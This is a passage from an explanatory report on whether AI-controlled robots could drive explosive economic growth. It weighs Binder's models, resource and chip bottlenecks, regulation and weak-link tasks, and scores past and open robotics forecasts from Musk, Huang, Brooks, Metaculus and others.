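All the figures from the discussion of robot-made robots onward apply only once AI and robots can do nearly all physical work. Davidson and Hadshar count from the point when AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies. Binder counts from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and wrote in August that current systems were not close to it. Robots can't yet do most assembly jobs, let alone repair the machines in a gear factory.

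Binder argues that AGI would bring capable robots with it, because an AI that could do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would already understand space, physics and real-time control. He adds that people have done skilled work through crude machines for decades, for instance by handling radioactive material with remote manipulators. He answers the argument about touch by pointing to amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, with no sense of touch. This is good evidence that useful work doesn't require a perfect robot hand, but it is a weaker reply to Brooks, because someone who uses a hook still feels the pull of the cable and has a lifetime's knowledge of how objects behave.

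So the calculations can't show whether or when an industrial explosion will begin. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but barely addresses how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

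### Would materials or energy run out?

Binder's answer on metals is mostly convincing. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Copper is the most worrying of the common metals. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and in an economy ten times as large, extracting each ton of copper might take more than three times as much equipment. But manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is abundant, though motors and cables would be somewhat bulkier.

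Oil supply is a limit, because the world has already used about half of the oil it can recover, and building an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Binder therefore also models an economy that runs on electricity. With factories running day and night, the growth rate falls from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At those rates the economy would double in about 17 and 18 months, before allowing for construction delays and consumption. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the solar figure is too optimistic for today's technology.

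Energy also limits how fast an economy that depends on solar panels can grow, because each panel has to run for some time before it has produced as much energy as it took to make. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* puts this time at about a year for today's panels, mostly because manufacturers build them to last for decades outdoors. Binder thinks thin panels designed to last one year could produce that much energy in days, but they would need materials that nobody yet makes at scale.

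Chips could be a worse bottleneck than metals. Another commenter argued that chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they might limit growth after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips, even if expensive, are a small part of the total equipment, but he acknowledged that he hadn't studied them in detail and that a broader category in his tables could hide a shortage. The whole method has this weakness, because he measures both steel and lithography machines in dollars and assumes that twice the money buys twice the output. That is roughly true for steel, but doubling spending on a machine that only one or two companies know how to make might not double output for years.

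### Would anyone allow it, or want it?

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists regulation among nine counterarguments to the idea that AI could make economies grow about ten times faster. Binder accepts that rules would slow this growth but doubts that they could stop it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and if the United States held back, China might not. To stop the growth, every country would have to ban the robots and keep the ban even if others were getting rich from them.

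Nuclear power is a partial counterexample, since it stalled worldwide even though each country could set its own policy. But countries that built few reactors lost little, because they had other sources of electricity. The pressure to join in would be much stronger for a country whose rivals doubled their industry every year, because it would quickly fall behind.

A robot economy could grow beside the old one without replacing it, so slow adoption, which held back electricity in old factories, may be less of an obstacle. In a simple model by Binder, investors put a fixed share of national output into automated factories, which reinvest everything they make. The economy doubles in about five years if that share is 13%, roughly what America now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is only 0.1%. A few determined investors would be enough to start the process, and everyone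 else's caution would delay it by less than one might expect.

Some people doubt that there would be buyers for all this output. One commenter asked who would be buying a car every other day. Binder answers that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. At one doubling a year, output would reach that level in only three or four years. Growth could then continue only through new kinds of goods, or through countries and companies building to outcompete or outgun one another, and neither is much of a reason to want it to continue.

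### The least automated step

The most serious objection is that the tasks robots can't do would limit output. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which every task is essential, so total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited. They call the slow tasks weak links. For example, a factory with infinitely many robot welders and one human inspector can ship only as much as the inspector can check.

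Binder agrees that such a limit exists but thinks it is a long way off. If people have to do one task in 20, everyone who used to do the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow 20-fold before workers run short. He expects that by then somebody will have automated the last task too.

| Share of the work that still needs people | How far output can grow before workers run short | Doublings |
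|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 |
| 20% | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 5% | 20 times | 4.3 |
| 1% | 100 times | 6.6 |

Robots that could do half of all physical work would be far more capable than today's and would transform many industries, but by this arithmetic output could double only once before people again became the limit. Nearly all the explosive growth would come from automating the last fifth of the work, which is likely to include the tasks hardest for robots, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine in a cramped space.

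The table also rests on a generous assumption, that anyone can do the remaining tasks. A former delivery driver might learn to load parts into a machine within a day, but learning to repair it could take years. If the remaining work needed rare skills, a shortage of skilled workers would limit production much sooner, unless AI could guide beginners through the work. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to provide this kind of guidance in their first stage, but it might matter most near the end of automation, when a few difficult jobs are holding up everything else.

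## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Forecasts about robots range from machines that assemble copies of themselves by 2028 to robot hands that are still "pathetic" in 2036. The target dates of some forecasts have already passed, and those that gave a number and a year are the easiest to check.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Elon Musk told Tesla's staff in March 2025 that the company hoped to make about 5,000 Optimus robots that year and about 50,000 in 2026. Omdia counted about 150 shipped in 2025. The 2026 target looks even harder to reach, because TechNode's figures imply that all the makers outside China together shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Those figures may leave out robots that Tesla keeps for its own factories, but Tesla would have to be keeping tens of thousands of them to be on track.

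Volunteer forecasters on the public website Metaculus were much more doubtful than Musk. In June 2025, their forecast for *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots by the end of 2027?* was 10%. Mass production here means making 1,000 identical humanoids that work autonomously. That is a fiftieth of Musk's target for 2026, and Tesla has an extra year to reach it. By September 2025, the forecasters had lowered Tesla's chance to 8% and gave China a 95% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2025. AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000 that year, though the forecast about China was fairly safe because only a few months remained.

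Jensen Huang claimed that humanoids would reach human-level ability in 2026, but according to TechSpot, he said in the same session that fine motor skills were extremely hard and that robots still needed a sense of touch. He expected whole-body movement to improve first, then grasping, then fine dexterity. He was right about the order, since the fastest humanoid now beats the men's world record over 100 metres. But with less than four weeks of 2026 left, his date was wrong, as no robot has cleaned a whole kitchen, and in July one of the best screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts.

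Huang's prediction of a "ChatGPT moment" is harder to judge. He called it "around the corner" in January 2025. A year later, Fortune (2026) noted that Nvidia declared the moment "here" in its press release, while Huang said "nearly here" in his speech. Fortune also points out that the models behind ChatGPT had existed for several years, and that the change was a product people could easily use. By that test the moment hasn't come, because most humanoids still go to performers, researchers and data collectors.

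Jacob Rintamaki, who writes about robotics, made the most precise claim for 2026 in *The One Nine Thesis*. He wrote that manipulation could reach human speed, with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world, by the end of the year. Robots have passed 90% on tasks they have trained for, and a few do those tasks at close to human speed. But Physical Intelligence's π0.7 succeeds at 60% to 80% of unfamiliar tasks, most of them short, and no robot has shown speed, reliability and generality together. The claim has therefore failed in its general form. However, Rintamaki wrote only "could", without giving a probability, and he admitted that the tests for measuring this were primitive.

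In support of his forecast, Rintamaki noted that 1X had taught its robot new behaviours with 900 hours of video filmed from a person's point of view and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought such sources could grow more than 100-fold in 2026. A 100-fold increase would mean about 90,000 hours of video. Generalist already had over 500,000 hours of data by April, although of a different kind. So the industry got the data he hoped for, but 90% general reliability didn't follow within the year.

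### Brooks marks his own predictions

Rodney Brooks has the longest public record of dated forecasts about robots. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews the predictions he published on 1 January 2018. He has reviewed them every year since and promises to continue until 2050. In mid-2026 he settled seven more predictions in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some 18 months early.

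| Prediction from 2018 | Brooks's date | State of play |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major American city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something very close about eight years early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | Not before 2028 | Very likely to hold |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
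| A robot that helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | No robot reliably does even one, according to Brooks |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product not before 2030 | No demonstration by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030, but by 2040 | Open |

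This record is much better than that of the car executives, who had missed all 18 of the self-driving car deadlines on Brooks's list that had passed. But Brooks scores his own predictions, and most of them are only that something won't happen before a certain year. Such a prediction can fail only if the technology arrives early, and someone who in 2018 had answered "not before 2028" to every question about robots would also have scored well. He made fewer predictions with a latest date, such as dexterous hands by 2040, which are riskier.

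Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall, because he expected more progress by now on elder care and parcel delivery than he has seen. His predictions can still score well, since a "not before" prediction holds when the technology is late.

Brooks was clearly too pessimistic about driverless taxis. He counts his forecast as only a partial miss, because Waymo's cars can get help from remote staff, and in 2018 "driverless" meant that nobody would help. That is a fair description of what people promised, but passengers still ride with nobody at the wheel. He also wrote that the cars were believed to need help every few miles. In California this year, they needed it 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles.

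Brooks's prediction about 50 cities should prove correct, although he underestimated Waymo here as well. He assumed that Waymo would reach ten cities in 2026 and then have to grow fivefold in a year. It is now in 15 cities, so it would have to add 35 more by the end of 2027.

Brooks sometimes underrates what robots can already do, though that doesn't in itself make his forecasts wrong. In January he wrote that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work, but by then Agility's Digit had been moving totes at GXO's warehouse for a year and a half.

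Other sceptics have had to revise their views, including Benjie Holson, whose first household challenges were completed much sooner than he expected. The annual report State of AI predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off, but it roughly doubled, from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. The report maintains that it was right about the product but wrong about how much investment it would attract. That mistake also matters for forecasts of ability, because investment can fund research for years before the robots are useful.

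### Forecasts that are still open

Most of the forecasters below didn't say what would prove them right, so the tests in the last column are suggestions.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | A reasonable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | Robot models reach a "GPT-3.0" stage | Mid-2027 | A model does most short new tasks after seeing a few examples, with no further training |
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | A robot assembles another of its own kind | By the end of 2028 | It works from a kit of ordinary parts, without human help |
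| Jensen Huang, in March 2025 | Humanoids are widely used in factories | March 2030 | At least 50,000 do factory work, which is 1% of the number of industrial robots |
| Brooks, in September 2025 | No profitable humanoid yet, even with minimal dexterity | September 2035 | No customer has earned back the full cost of humanoids that handle varied objects |
| Morgan Stanley | Nearly a billion humanoids | 2050 | A count of robots in use |

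Gao's forecast is more cautious than Huang's. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it was impressive but unreliable, and it interested mostly programmers. ChatGPT came 29 months later. If robots reached their GPT-3 moment in mid-2027 and then followed the same schedule, their ChatGPT moment would come at about the end of 2029, four years after Nvidia announced it. Gao's company makes the humanoids that plug in connectors at CATL, so he knows what getting one to work in a factory requires.

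Gajewski's forecast could come true without much progress in robot AI. A company could design a robot with a few large parts that click together, then train another robot only to assemble it. A robot that could assemble one with ordinary screws and loose cables would be a big advance on today's robots, which can't assemble a dressing table.

Huang's 2025 forecast has a good chance of coming true if it is judged only by the number of robots. Manufacturers received nearly 3,000 of the 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, or about 13%. If shipments kept doubling every seven or eight months and that share stayed the same, the total shipped to manufacturers would pass 50,000 in 2028. But many of those robots might still be on trial, as many are now.

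Morgan Stanley's figure of a billion humanoids by 2050 would require slower growth than the current trend. The industry had shipped about 40,000 humanoids by mid-2026, so reaching a billion would take between 14 and 15 doublings. At the present pace, that would happen around 2035. Getting there by 2050 would take one doubling about every 20 months, or growth of about 50% a year, not counting replacements for robots that wear out.

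But hardly any complicated machine keeps up such growth for long. Brooks was most surprised by SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, a rate he calls very high for any complex technology. Humanoids would have to grow faster than that for three times as long.

Brooks also predicts that over the decade to 2036, the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, even though it may improve markedly. Because there is no agreed test for "pathetic", almost any result short of a human hand would fit his prediction.

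### What the crowd expects

No broad expert survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover when robots will do most physical work. The best pooled forecasts come from Metaculus, which released a series of robotics questions with Epoch AI in April 2026 alongside Denain and Rivière's report. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* lists robotics questions around the announcement of that series. They had these values on 5 December.

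| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When could general-purpose robots first put up a small house without human help? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will a state or organisation launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| How many robotics companies will reach a value of over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| What share of the world's precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
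| What is the most drone deliveries that will be made in one year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| Will any armed forces deploy at least 5,000 robot dogs in an active conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

Only the question about the house mainly tests what robots can do. August 2032 is less than six years away, and today's robots still need a person to drive the screws into a shelf. The forecasters evidently expect progress to accelerate, or perhaps they are thinking of a specialised machine that prints walls. With only 16 forecasters, two or three enthusiasts can also shift the estimate a lot.

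The question about ground robots is mostly about production, since soldiers steer most of these machines remotely. Forecasters on Metaculus cite about 15,000 for Ukraine alone in 2025 and 30,000 expected in 2026. If that number doubled every year, Ukraine would reach 480,000 in 2030, about half of the required million, so a 25% chance of reaching the threshold seems reasonable.

An older question is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 45% in October 2025 and 74% by July 2026. Many humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the answer depends on how well the robot has to learn. A robot that learns one simple task from a video might satisfy the wording but still not be useful in a kitchen.

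In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus also estimated that companies would sell about 3.5 million humanoids for housework worldwide before 2031. Brooks mentions a humanoid maker's chief executive who expects them in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million robots, nearly four times the forecasters' estimate for the whole world. Even the forecasters' estimate is about 87 times the number of humanoids of every kind shipped by mid-2026.

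Metaculus forecasters can be very accurate about the near future. They recently predicted American online spending on Cyber Monday to within 2%. But they had years of similar data for that question, and the answer came within weeks. Nobody has comparable data on robots that build houses, so that success is little reason to trust their forecast of when a robot will build one.

### What do the forecasters stand to gain?

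The most optimistic forecasters sell robots, supply robot makers (as Nvidia does) or work with those companies' investors. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that rewards Musk partly for delivering a million robots. Gao and Gajewski need customers and investors, and Morgan Stanley, like other investment banks, earns fees when companies raise money. Brooks has the opposite incentive, because his company's wheeled robots compete with humanoids for warehouse customers.

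Forecasts that go against the forecaster's interest deserve more weight. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal article from December 2025 in which several heads of humanoid companies tried to lower expectations. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics and used to work at Apple, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. He thinks humanoids are the right idea but the technology isn't ready. Hand-held computers did eventually succeed, but Apple took 14 years to get from the Newton to the iPhone.

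### What counts as a useful robot?

Some forecasters also disagree about what robots lack. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one speaker considers a future in which software is good enough to operate today's robot bodies, and the main question is how many there are. The other, Timothy, replies that those bodies are nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. What robots lack affects the forecast date, because a company can send better software to every robot overnight but has to build and fit better hands one by one. Teleoperation is a partial test, because if a person can do a job by controlling a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job.

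Brooks and Jonathan Hurst of Agility disagree less than they seem to. Brooks says the first profitable humanoid is more than ten years away, while Hurst's company has an order for 1,000 humanoids over three years. But Agility mainly sells a robot that carries plastic boxes, which takes strength and balance but very little finger control. Brooks is writing about dexterity, for jobs like picking a match out of a box. Hurst himself expects useful work in homes to take ten years. Agility could make a profit in 2029 without proving Brooks wrong, unless gripping a box counts as "minimal dexterity", and Brooks doesn't say whether it does.

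The word "humanoid" is just as loosely defined. Between 2012 and 2018, Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics delivered thousands of robots to factories that he calls upper-body humanoids. One of them, in Oregon, ran for 35,236 hours before it was shut down in late 2025. That is more than half the total hours Agility reports for all its Digit robots at customers' sites. Brooks expects companies to replace the legs with wheels and many of the hands with simple grippers, and still call the result a humanoid. If such a machine makes money in 2030, Huang could count it as a success for humanoids, even though it would also fit the change of design Brooks predicted.
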